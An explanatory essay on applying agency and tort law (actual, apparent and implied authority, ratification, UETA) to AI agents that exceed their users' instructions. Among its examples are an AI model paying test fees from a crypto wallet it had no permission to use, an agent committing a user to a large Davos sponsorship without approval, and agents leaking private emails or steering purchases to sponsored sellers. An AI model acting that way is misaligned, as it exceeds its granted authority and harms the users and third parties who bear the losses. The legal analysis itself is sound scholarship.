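# Attributing intent to autonomous systems that exceed their instructions in agency and tort law

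## Agents in law and autonomous software

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a stored payment card, without a human approving each step. While pursuing that goal, it may do something its user did not ask for. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) lists several cases of software exceeding its user's wishes, including a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs after taxes and fees. No human chose that purchase, but the seller has been paid and someone has to bear the cost.

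Lawyers in common-law countries would look for an answer in agency law and tort law. Agency law covers people who act for others and determines when one person's signature commits another. Tort law covers compensation for wrongful harm, including harm to strangers. Judges developed both with human beings in mind, and much of the difficulty comes from fitting software into them.

### Principal, legal agent and third party

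The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the leading American summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. It arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to the other, the legal agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. The relationship requires neither a written contract nor payment. The legal agent then owes fiduciary duties, above all a duty to put the principal's interests first, and the principal keeps the right to give new instructions or end the relationship.

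The relationship is useful because of its effect on third parties, the outsiders who deal with the legal agent. If a restaurant's buyer orders fish within her authority, the resulting contract is between the fishmonger and the restaurant. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that principals cannot choose which of these contracts to honor, because they would keep the profitable ones and disown the rest, and third parties could never rely on a representative. But if the buyer conceals that she is buying for someone else, the fishmonger can hold her to the contract personally, and if she exceeds her authority, she may have to cover the loss.

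A person can sue in tort without having a contract with anyone involved. A cyclist knocked down by a delivery van can sue the driver in negligence if she proves that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of a reasonable driver, that this fault caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Other torts, such as battery, require intent, and a few require no fault at all. The driver is liable for his own negligence even if he was doing exactly what his employer wanted. His employer may also be vicariously liable because of their relationship, even if the employer was not at fault. The cyclist therefore has two possible defendants, but if software drives the van, there is no driver to sue.

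### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" without its legal meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) takes its non-legal definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, including a thermostat. This definition doesn't require anyone's consent, and an agent succeeds by scoring well on whatever measure the programmer has set. Desai and Riedl distinguish the engineer's agent, a tool that adds to its user's capacity, from the legal agent, who extends the principal's legal personality.

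The two senses of "agent" overlap, which is why people still confuse them. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes research systems that decide which sources to trust, how to weigh conflicting material and how to structure a report, while the human user controls what the report is for. A principal also expects a good legal agent to choose the means to ends that the principal sets. But a vendor who calls a product an "agent" is describing how it works, not whether its acts bind anyone. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes Lord Herschell's complaint in the House of Lords in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent".

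### Programs as instruments

Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency briefly addresses whether a program can be a legal agent. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, writes Restatements to distil the case law of the states into numbered rules with comments and illustrations. No court has to follow one. However, no single federal statute governs agency in the United States, and Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat this Restatement as an authoritative reference. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case over an unlawful text-message advertisement. The federal appeals court applied the Restatement as the federal common law of agency and relied on one of its comments in particular. English and Singaporean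 courts work from decided cases and treatises instead.

Under comment e, a principal or a legal agent must be a person, meaning one that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Animals, inanimate objects and computer programs do not qualify. The comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are still the same as for the malfunction of any other instrument. Kleinberger (2011), an American textbook, gives the same rule for a program that serves as a go-between.

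Seng and Tan defend this position with the Restatement's illustration of a dog. An owner trains the dog to collect beer from the local shop and pays the shop afterward. One day the dog goes without being told. The owner must still pay, because the owner acted through the dog, which was not a legal agent acting on the owner's behalf. They find the same reasoning in the official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model statute behind most American state law on electronic contracts. It states that whoever employs an automated tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own".

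The view that software is its user's instrument still has force in court. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI-powered browser that visited Amazon's site for its users. Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* reports that the judges treated the human user as the person accessing Amazon and the browser as the tool. The judges were applying computer-misuse statutes, so the case supports the instrument view in agency and tort law only by analogy.

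Comment e's rule that programs are instruments of their users settles contract cases more clearly than tort cases. In contract, whoever sets an ordering system running is bound by its orders. In tort, a carpenter whose hammer breaks and injures a passer-by is not liable merely for having held it; the passer-by must show that the carpenter was careless or that the manufacturer sold a defective hammer. Comment e treats a malfunctioning program like any other malfunctioning instrument, so the same ordinary rules determine liability. Its phrase "the persons who use them" also does not identify anyone in particular when one firm has trained a system, another has configured it and a third party's customer has typed the instruction.

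Comment e dates from 2006 and describes programs as instruments "at present". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, argues that its drafters had in mind automated programs that follow fixed rules, and that systems able to handle unanticipated situations should be recognised as persons for the purposes of agency law. Kolt calls the Restatement's position the apparent consensus but notes that the Restatement cites only one supporting article, from 2000, and omits earlier opposing scholarship. Seng and Tan's defence rests partly on the claim that artificial agents have no true autonomy, which is harder to maintain about systems that now work through day-long tasks on their own.

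The legal conclusion does not depend on that claim. A child who understands the task can serve as a legal agent, even though she could not bind herself to the same contract, because she is a person with rights and duties. A program does not acquire rights or duties by becoming more skilled. A legislature or a court would have to confer them, and Powell is essentially arguing that one should.

### Borrowing the rules without the status

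Many scholars accept that software cannot be a legal agent but still want to use agency law, because delegated discretion raises the same problems whether a person or a machine exercises it. Kolt gives the example of a system instructed to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months with an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the system may use any platform, whether it must report back, and whether it may hand part of the work to another system. Judges have answered such questions about human representatives for centuries.

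Fairness is another argument for applying agency law to software. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, holds that agency rules exist so that principals who act through others do not escape the consequences of their choices. A firm that delegates to software gains in much the same way as one that delegates to staff. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), prefers the agency analogy to comparisons with products, animals or "electronic persons". Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes updating agency law step by step for software that does human-like things without being a person. Desai and Riedl are more cautious. They would use agency law to specify the harms to avoid, and let engineers meet that specification by technical means.

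Cheong and colleagues make the fullest case against applying agency law to AI agents. They first argue that agency law assumes a principal and a legal agent who have agreed to deal with each other, whereas model trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence an AI agent at once. The user cannot see or change most of what controls it. Outsiders can also influence it by planting instructions in a document that it reads.

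Their next objection is that the systems cannot perform a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and an experiment in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. These findings are good reasons not to trust the systems with much, but they are weaker as an argument about legal status. A human estate agent who takes bribes is still a legal agent, and she breaches a duty of loyalty only because being an agent gives her that duty.

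The objection about sanctions is more fundamental, because a human representative stays within bounds partly from fear of losing money, reputation or liberty, and software has none of these to lose. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the Cheong paper, gives the example of a seller who wants to hide a crack in a house from buyers. The human estate agent refuses because she could lose her licence and face a lawsuit, while a model without safety guardrails drafts the false disclosure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a model may have learned a great deal of law from books but gets no feedback from legal consequences. Liability can still change how a system behaves, but only indirectly, by giving the firms behind it a reason to retrain, restrict or withdraw it.

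Agency law is most awkward to apply to AI when a system acts outside its mandate. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, warns that agency law stops being useful just where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. A human agent who oversteps that authority bears the loss, but software cannot, so the loss would stay with the third party. Seng and Tan note that some advocates of legal-agent status for software want it precisely because it would relieve users of liability for unplanned behaviour. Agency law is therefore a better guide to what an instruction covered than to who should pay when a system exceeded it.

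### Why every claim ends at a person or firm

Software cannot be a defendant because it has no legal capacity to be sued and no property from which to pay damages. Seng and Tan show that attempts to treat it as one quickly fail. A human agent who exceeds her authority is liable to the third party because she implicitly promised that she had that authority, but a program can make no such promise. If the third party instead enforces the promise against the user as the program's owner, the user becomes both principal and agent. If the third party enforces it against the developer, every software company becomes its customers' agent. Some AI agents also create sub-agents for part of a task and, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, often destroy them when the task is complete, so the sub-agent that acted may no longer exist when the claim begins.

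In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount, which the airline then refused. Before a civil tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued, in essence, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the argument. Even the more inventive ways of giving a system legal personhood would leave an ordinary defendant to sue. Powell describes a scheme in which a system would control a limited liability company with no human members, but a claimant would then sue the company and recover whatever it owned. Under proposals to put legal duties on the system itself, somebody else would still have to pay.

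The candidates are the developer, the operator and the principal. Suppose a traveller asks an online travel firm's assistant to book her a hotel in Lisbon. She is the principal, the person who instructs the system and for whom it acts. The term is used loosely here because the system is not her legal agent, though the travel firm may well be. The firm is the operator because it configures the system, gives it access to booking sites and runs it. The company that trained the underlying model is a developer, as is any separate company that built the booking product around it. The hotel is the third party.

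An airline that runs a chatbot on its own website is both operator and principal, because the chatbot acts for the airline. The customer is the third party, even if the chatbot feels like the customer's own assistant. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes the same point about a passenger who books a cheap flight through an airline's own AI agent.

When an autonomous system does something nobody foresaw, a court has to ask separately whether the principal authorised the act, whether anyone intended it and, if so, who, and who must pay. A traveller may owe for a hotel room she never authorised her booking system to reserve if she led the hotel to reasonably believe that the system had authority to book it. A stranger harmed by a system may recover damages from an operator that set it up carelessly, even if the operator intended no harm.

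## Actual authority and the reasonable reading of instructions

If the principal authorised an act, most of the other legal questions no longer need answering. When the act is a purchase, for example, the principal owes the price, and nobody has to look for a wrongdoer. Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has actual authority when, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes from the principal's manifestations that the principal wishes the agent to act that way. Manifestations are anything the principal says or does that conveys a wish, which can include a nod or a habit of paying certain bills.

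Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a chapter of a free online law textbook, splits section 2.01 into two requirements, that the agent's belief was reasonable and that it rested on something the principal said or did. An office manager may be sure that her employer would like a new coffee machine, but if she got the idea from a colleague, she has no authority to buy one.

Authority depends on what the legal agent believes when she acts. A buyer who orders fish for a restaurant at nine o'clock on clear instructions has authority, even if the price collapses at ten and the restaurant wishes she had waited. But under section 3.09, her authority ends when circumstances change so much that she should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the restaurant tells her on Monday to stock up for a wedding and she hears on Wednesday that it has been called off, she can't place the order on Thursday.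 An AI agent that works on one task for a day or longer can run into the same problem, because an instruction that covered a purchase in the morning may not cover it by the evening.

### Express authority, implied authority and incidental acts

Under section 2.02, a principal's instruction covers acts that the principal designated or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the legal agent reasonably understands those objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) makes the usual division of actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal explicitly directed, and implied authority, which covers what is necessary or incidental to that. A driver whom the principal tells to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, even though nobody mentioned petrol, but may not sell the principal's house,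 because no reasonable person would think that delivering a package involved it.

Most disputes are about the word "incidental". Comment d to section 2.02, which the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit cited in *Dye v. Tamko*, treats it as natural to assume that a principal wants the legal agent to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". In that case, summarised in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), homeowners had hired roofers to buy and install shingles whose packaging carried the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause. The homeowners never saw the packaging, but the court held them to the clause because accepting the seller's terms was incidental to buying the shingles and because the law attributes the roofers' notice of the terms to the homeowners.

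An arbitration clause can also fall outside an agent's authority. In one of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school and slips in a clause requiring arbitration of any claim Paul has over the old bullying. Adam has authority to buy the books but not to accept that clause. The textbook also cites *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. Similarly, a shopping system that ticks "I accept the terms" has authority to accept the ordinary terms of sale, but not a waiver of unrelated rights.

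The rule in international commercial practice is much the same. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, an entry in a collection of transnational commercial principles, extends an agent's authority to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose, unless there are clear signs that the authority is narrower.

An act can be necessary to the task and still be unauthorised. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees for testing it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. After failing to get free tokens, the model paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were worth very little. The test could not run without fees, but under section 2.02 necessity depends on what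 a legal agent would reasonably take the principal to want, and a principal who wants an app tested does not normally want the fees paid from a wallet the agent has no permission to use.

### Ambiguous orders

The leading case on unclear instructions is *Ireland v. Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872. A Liverpool merchant wrote to agents in Mauritius for 500 tons of sugar within a price limit, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents read the letter as permission to buy what they could, and shipped about 400 tons, which was all they could get at that price. The merchant had meant one full cargo or nothing, and refused the sugar. The House of Lords held that he had to accept it because the letter could be read as the agents had read it, and they had acted in good faith.

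American courts apply the same rule. The Supreme Court of Louisiana had already held in 1851 that if an instruction can fairly be read two ways and the legal agent follows the reading the principal did not intend, the principal is bound by the act and the legal agent owes nothing, provided there was no bad faith. The rule is fair because the principal could have chosen clearer words.

*Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York dispute over a cargo for Bombay and Calcutta, shows a limit on that reasoning. The court said that the ambiguous phrase would have excused the defendants if it had appeared in the plaintiff's letters of instruction to them. The protection therefore depends on whose words were unclear. This matters for AI agents because they act on more than the user's request. The operator has usually written standing instructions that the user never sees, and the developer has trained the system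 to interpret instructions in certain ways. If the ambiguity is in the operator's text, there is little reason to make the user bear the loss.

Section 2.02(2) of the Restatement narrows the protection further. If the legal agent knows that the principal gives a word a special meaning, that meaning controls. When a chef always says "a case" to mean six bottles and his buyer knows it, she can't order twelve and rely on the ordinary meaning. If the legal agent knows of no special meaning, the court asks how a reasonable person in that position would read the words, given the context, the facts the legal agent has notice of, and the duty of loyalty. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, calls that duty the benchmark for interpreting instructions. Under it, a legal agent may not choose a reading just because it suits him.

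A legal agent must also sometimes ask before acting. In the 1860s, a legal agent in Mauritius who wrote to Liverpool for clarification would have waited weeks for a reply and might have lost the sugar to another buyer. By 1983, the English Court of Appeal thought in *European Asian Bank v. Punjab & Sind Bank* that a legal agent facing an obvious ambiguity may well have to clear it up first if time permits, especially given modern communications. An AI agent can usually message its user in seconds, so the excuse for not asking is weaker still. But as Kolt notes, a legal agent who keeps asking reduces the benefit of delegating. A traveller does not want to approve each search of a hotel site, though she probably does want to approve a non-refundable booking for two weeks. The duty to ask makes most sense where the step is expensive or hard to reverse.

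Comment h to section 2.02 identifies acts that a reasonable agent should assume the principal has not authorised, even if the wording of the instructions could cover them. They include crimes and torts, gifts and other acts with no prospect of economic advantage to the principal, and acts whose legal consequences are serious and separate from the transaction the principal ordered. The waiver of Paul's bullying claims would fall into the last category.

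PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked an AI agent running a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. An instruction to run a shop leaves room for discounts and free samples, but nobody could reasonably read it as permission to give everything away.

An instruction only to make money can raise questions of illegality. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that the options available to a failing business were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. An instruction to make money does not authorise such options. A principal who wants a crime committed has to say so,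 and even then the legal agent has no duty to obey, since section 8.09 requires compliance only with lawful instructions.

### Discretion and information

Kolt argues that such gaps in instructions are permanent and often deliberate. People delegate because the other party will be better placed to decide when the time comes, and they could not list every contingency anyway. The instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform does not specify which customers to target or how to market the goods. Comment f to section 2.02 requires a legal agent in this position to infer, "in a reasonable manner", what the principal wants. Kolt describes authority on this view as a continuing process of interpretation and exchange.

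A system can often do more than it is authorized to do. Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, on the point that fiduciaries may use delegated power for a narrower range of purposes than they are able to. A system's access to a card with a $10,000 limit is weak evidence that its user wanted it to spend $10,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds the same gap in the technical protocols that connect AI agents to other services. These protocols can establish that a system had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

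Discretion is also hard to police because the person exercising it usually knows more than the principal does, a problem economists call information asymmetry. An employer can't fully judge an applicant's skills before hiring or the quality of the work afterwards, and Kolt finds both difficulties with AI agents. A user may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business task, and may be unable to tell later whether it did so properly. Because profit is much easier to measure than whether the system misled customers to earn it, a system can meet its target at the expense of things the user cared about but never wrote down.

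The law imposes a duty of disclosure on human agents. A legal agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to have or that matter to the task, and must show that the disclosure was sufficient. Kolt points out that this duty depends on what the legal agent "knows" or "should know", and that there is no settled way to determine either for an AI system. The test for actual authority is hard to apply to AI systems for the same reason.

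### A test that needs a mind

Sections 2.01 and 2.02 describe the legal agent in mental terms, as someone who "believes", "understands", has "notice" of circumstances and attaches a "known" meaning to the principal's words. A program cannot be a legal agent, so strictly speaking there is no agent whose belief a court could examine.

Some of the tests for whether a human agent read instructions reasonably can easily be adapted to autonomous systems. To assess notice, a court could look at which messages and documents the system had opened. To assess good faith, it could look at whose interests the operator or developer had set the system up to serve. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The system finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the system has a deal with that seller. Both prices satisfy the literal instruction. A human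 agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, and this reading of the instruction deserves no more protection because software acted on it.

Reasonable belief is harder to replace. A court could ask how a reasonable human in the system's place would have read the instruction, how a reasonable system of that kind would have read it, or what the principal could reasonably have expected. These questions have different answers when a system follows the words of an instruction but defeats its purpose. Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, describes the typical failure: the objective omits something "that you do actually care about", and the system pushes that thing to an extreme. Suppose a café owner writes, "Get our monthly electricity bill as low as possible." The system cancels the supply contract, which brings the bill to zero but triggers a $600 termination fee and thaws the freezers.

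A reasonable human would never have read the message that way. Anyone managing a café knows that it needs power, so the cancellation was unauthorised by this standard. The standard has the advantage of being close to section 2.02, where both subsections on interpretation refer to a "reasonable person". It is difficult to apply because no human is really in the system's place. The system may have read 4,000 of the owner's emails in a minute, including one about plans to close for the winter, and a human manager would not have read them. The sensible adjustment is to imagine a human who had the same documents.

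Asking what a reasonable system of that kind would have done is more realistic about what software can do, but the answer depends on the rest of the market. If most comparable products would have kept the electricity on, the cancellation was unauthorised. If half of them would also have followed the instruction too literally, the system behaved normally, and the owner has apparently authorised something that no person would have thought she wanted. The authority she gave would also change with each new release. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard under which a system should check constraints, disclose its uncertainty, confirm steps with the user and keep a log. Yao offers it as a measure of the developer's duty of care, and it works better for judging a design than for deciding what a customer agreed to.

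A test based on the principal's reasonable expectations does not require the machine to have a mind. The café owner did not expect to lose her electricity supply and had no reason to, so the cancellation was again unauthorised. But suppose that last month she told the system to minimise the phone bill, and it cancelled the phone line. If she now uses the same wording for electricity, she has reason to expect a cancellation, and the test would treat it as authorised. That seems right as between her and the operator, but it is an odd way to define authority, because a user who expects the worst from her system would authorise more than a user who trusts it.

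A court that wants to stay close to existing law would probably ask how a reasonable human with the system's information would have understood the instruction. It could then consider the owner's experience with the phone line as part of the context. The human standard does not always give an easy answer. Riedl and Desai describe a system that buys groceries with an implied instruction to get the best price, just after an outbreak of bird flu has sharply raised the price of eggs, a staple. One sensible shopper would buy the eggs, another would leave them on the shelf, and a third would call to ask, which is often the best response to an unclear order.

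### The Davos sponsorship

The best-known real example so far concerns Sebastian Heyneman, whose story The New York Times reported in March 2026. As Yao recounts it, Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

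His express instruction covered a speaking slot or meetings, and the reported request did not mention money. The instruction plainly carried implied authority to write to strangers and propose times, and perhaps to pay a modest registration fee. The sponsorship was not necessary, since he got into the event for a small fraction of the price. It is more arguable whether the sponsorship was incidental, because sponsoring a conference is a familiar way to buy access to it. Yao accepts that when a user approves broad outreach, the ordinary language of authorisation "can then point both ways". For Yao, the answer depends on whether the payment was part of a plan the user shared or a route the system chose and never put to him.

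On these facts, Heyneman probably did not authorise the $31,000 commitment. A human assistant given the same request would know that committing that much money is a different kind of decision from sending emails, and would wait for him to wake up. Nothing in Yao's account suggests that the offer would have lapsed overnight. The organisers may still have had a claim through apparent authority, which depends on what he led them to believe.

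Small changes to the facts can reverse the answer. If Heyneman had set a spending cap of 5,000 francs, the sponsorship would have been outside his express instructions, with nothing left to interpret. A cap of 30,000 francs would instead help the organisers, because it would show that he expected to spend a large sum, and a sponsorship that came with a speaking slot would then look like a reasonable purchase. A sponsorship that bought only a logo on a banner would still be unauthorised, because he had asked for a slot or meetings.

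The answer would probably change too if there were no cap but the system had bought him a 20,000-franc sponsorship at a similar conference a year earlier and he had paid without comment. Section 2.02 lets a legal agent draw inferences from circumstances, and Singapore law also finds implied authority from the parties' conduct. Singapore Law Watch notes that earlier words and conduct may be evidence of a course of dealing. If he had paid but complained that he should have been asked, the earlier deal would count against authority, because the system would have had notice that he wanted to approve such payments.

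"Do whatever it takes to get me a slot" is the hardest variation. The phrase widens the choice of means, and from a chief executive with a large events budget it would very likely authorise spending 24,000 francs. But people also say it loosely. If the system had access to accounts showing that Heyneman couldn't pay, a reasonable person with the same information would not have taken him literally, since a contract he was certain to break would leave him worse off than no slot. The phrase would never authorise bribing the programme committee.

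If the offer expired at three in the morning, while Heyneman was asleep, the deadline would excuse the system for not asking him, but it would not by itself authorize the system to accept. A human assistant who could not reach him would still have to decide whether he would want to be committed to $31,000, and missing a sponsorship is seldom an emergency.

### Overspending and the missing repayment

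A human agent who exceeds her authority must make good the principal's loss. Riedl and Desai illustrate this with a document that has to go by overnight mail. The principal allows up to $100 and wants delivery by ten in the morning. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. Given recent problems with the mail, a legal agent who picks UPS has probably acted reasonably, and the principal bears the whole $95 although a cheaper service existed. Her authority ends at the $100 limit, so if she spends $150, she owes the principal the $50 above that limit, not the $75 above the cheapest price.

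DeMott explains that such losses, which the legal agent must repay, usually arise in one of two ways. Often the third party reasonably believed that the legal agent had authority, so the principal has to perform the contract. In other cases the principal defeats the third party's claim but spends money on lawyers to do so.

If software spends the $150, no one owes the $50 as the legal agent. If the carrier can hold the user to the price, the user pays $150 and has no agent to recover from. If the carrier cannot, it may have delivered a document for which no one owes the agreed fee. Either way, the rules on third parties leave the loss with an innocent party, unless that party has a separate claim against the operator or developer, for example for breach of contract or negligence. Such a claim may require proof of fault or depend on the vendor's terms, whereas a human agent is liable for exceeding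 her authority.

The threat of repayment also cannot make software careful. A payment card that declines anything above $100 can easily enforce a spending limit instead, but it is much harder to build a technical control that enforces "nothing that would embarrass me".

### Ratification

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The principal may ratify in words or by conduct, most commonly by keeping the benefit. Suppose an AI agent books the traveller a room in Lisbon at twice the price she had allowed. She sees the confirmation, says nothing and checks in. She can no longer object that the booking exceeded her instructions, and a human agent who had made the same booking would no longer owe her the excess.

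Even a principal's silence can be enough to show agreement. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered a clause on the principals' approval in a document about their agents' powers. Applying *Ireland v. Livingston*, the court held that the clause could reasonably mean that the agents might make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the principals gave notice that they would not perform. If the principals failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed.

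A principal must know what it is ratifying. In the Ninth Circuit text-message case that the American Law Institute summarises, one defendant had an agency relationship with the marketing firm that broke the law. The defendant still had not ratified the violation, because it did not know of it and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. This condition will be hard to apply to AI agents, which can send their users forty notifications a day. A user who never opens them does not know about the overpriced room. But a message headed "Payment of $3,000 confirmed" would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and a court could well hold the user to the booking if she ignored the message for a month.

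A principal also cannot ratify only part of a transaction. If Heyneman paid the nearly 4,000 euros as a first instalment on the sponsorship, knowing its terms, he risked adopting the entire debt of 24,000 francs. If he paid it as a separate price for attending, agreed after he had refused the sponsorship, he ratified nothing. Yao's account fits the separate price better, because Heyneman paid only after saying that he could not afford the original deal.

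Ratification is technically difficult to apply to software because a program is never a legal agent in the strict sense. In the same Ninth Circuit case, the court held that four other defendants could not have ratified the messages because the marketing firm was not their agent and had not claimed to be. By the same reasoning, a user who keeps what a program bought has arguably ratified nothing. Courts can reach a result similar to ratification by treating the order as the user's own communication, sent through a faulty instrument, which she adopts by keeping the goods. They could also find that she made a new contract when she kept them. The choice occasionally matters because ratification takes effect from the date of the original deal, while a new contract begins only when she accepts the goods, and by then the price may have changed or the seller may have withdrawn.

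A principal can ratify a tort as well as a contract. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that, under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a tort that the legal agent committed with actual authority or that the principal later ratified. Suppose a firm's AI agent publishes a false and damaging post about a competitor without being asked. The firm can fairly argue that the post was never its act if it takes the post down as soon as it finds out, but that argument becomes very difficult to make if it reads the post, notices that sales are up and leaves it online.

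## When a principal is bound by an act it did not authorise

A principal that neither authorised an act nor ratified it may still have to honour it. Suppose a furniture shop tells its sales manager never to discount by more than 10 per cent, and she sells a sofa at 15 per cent off to a customer who knows nothing of the limit. She had no actual authority to give that discount, but the shop must deliver the sofa at that price, because it gave her a job in which people normally agree prices. Her power to bind the shop is called apparent authority. It protects customers, who cannot see a principal's private instructions, and puts the loss on the principal, which could have told them about the limit.

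Section 2.03 of the Restatement requires the third party to reasonably believe that the person it deals with has authority, and that belief must be traceable to the principal's manifestations. Because the section applies to "an agent or other actor", a person who was never the principal's agent can still bind the principal. Apparent authority is therefore easier to adapt to software than ratification, although a court would still be applying it by analogy.

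### What the principal said or did

In *Freeman & Lockyer v. Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company's board let one director run the business, although it had never appointed him managing director. He hired architects, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay their fees because the board had let him act as managing director, and managing directors normally have power to hire architects.

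A firm that puts a chatbot on its sales page does something similar. In a June 2026 post on AI agents, the law firm FKKS expects third parties to argue that such a system's representations are the company's own. The argument is strong for list prices, refunds and delivery dates, which a shop assistant would also deal with, but it would be weak if the chatbot agreed to sell the firm's delivery van. A label by the chat window such as "your personal sales adviser" suggests that the chatbot can negotiate, while a notice that it cannot change prices removes that suggestion, provided the customer sees the notice before the deal.

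Giving an agent a payment card is a less obvious manifestation of authority, because the seller never sees the cardholder hand it over. The closest American precedent is *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), in which a company let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. American law usually caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but not where the person using the card had apparent authority. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held the company liable for the fuel because, by choosing to give the pilot the card, it had made him appear authorised to sellers who didn't know about the limit.

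A user who stores a card in a shopping system has done much the same. But having a card suggests only that the holder may make ordinary purchases. It is poor evidence that the holder may sign a two-year supply contract.

The organisers' claim in the Davos sponsorship dispute would depend on similar details. If the system wrote from Heyneman's own email account, he had enabled it to pass as him, and the organisers had good reason to think that he or someone he trusted was negotiating. If it wrote from a separate address and identified itself as his AI assistant, the system's messages may have been their only evidence that he wanted a sponsorship.

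### The system's own claims

A system cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it, because apparent authority must come from the principal. In *Armagas v. Mundogas* (1986), a manager falsely told the owners of a ship that his company had approved a three-year charter. The owners knew that he could not agree to such a charter on his own, and the company had done nothing to suggest that it had approved this one. The House of Lords held that the charter did not bind the company. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I am authorised to offer you 80 per cent off" adds nothing to the authority the firm has led customers to believe it has.

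English law has an awkward exception for agents who cannot approve a transaction but would normally report that it has been approved. In *First Energy v. Hungarian International Bank* (1993), the customer knew that the bank's senior manager in Manchester could not approve a loan. The Court of Appeal still held the bank to his letter saying that head office had approved it, because a manager in that position would normally pass on such decisions. The same reasoning could apply if a chatbot writes, "I've checked with the refunds team and they have approved this," when no such team exists. If customers normally learn of refund decisions through the chat window, the firm has chosen that channel and left them no other way to find out, so a customer could fairly rely on *First Energy*. Her case would be weaker if the firm always confirmed refunds by email.

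### A belief that is real and reasonable

A customer who knows that the furniture shop caps discounts at 10 per cent cannot insist on 15, even if every other customer could. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries and territories, held in *East Asia Company v. PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019) that a third party who fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made cannot rely on apparent authority either. A customer should therefore ask about an odd price, an unusual term or a promise outside the firm's line of business.

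Apparent authority can also outlast the principal's permission. Suppose a café's ordering system buys coffee from the same roaster every week, and on Monday the owner withdraws the system's permission to order without telling the roaster. If a queued task sends the usual order on Tuesday, the roaster can reasonably fill it and expect payment.

### Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

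An American buyer or seller may not need apparent authority, because a statute lets programs form contracts for the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is law in every state except New York, which has its own legislation. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. An electronic agent is not a legal agent, but under section 14 the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An individual can also contract with an electronic agent by taking a step that she is free to refuse and knows will complete the deal, such as pressing "buy".

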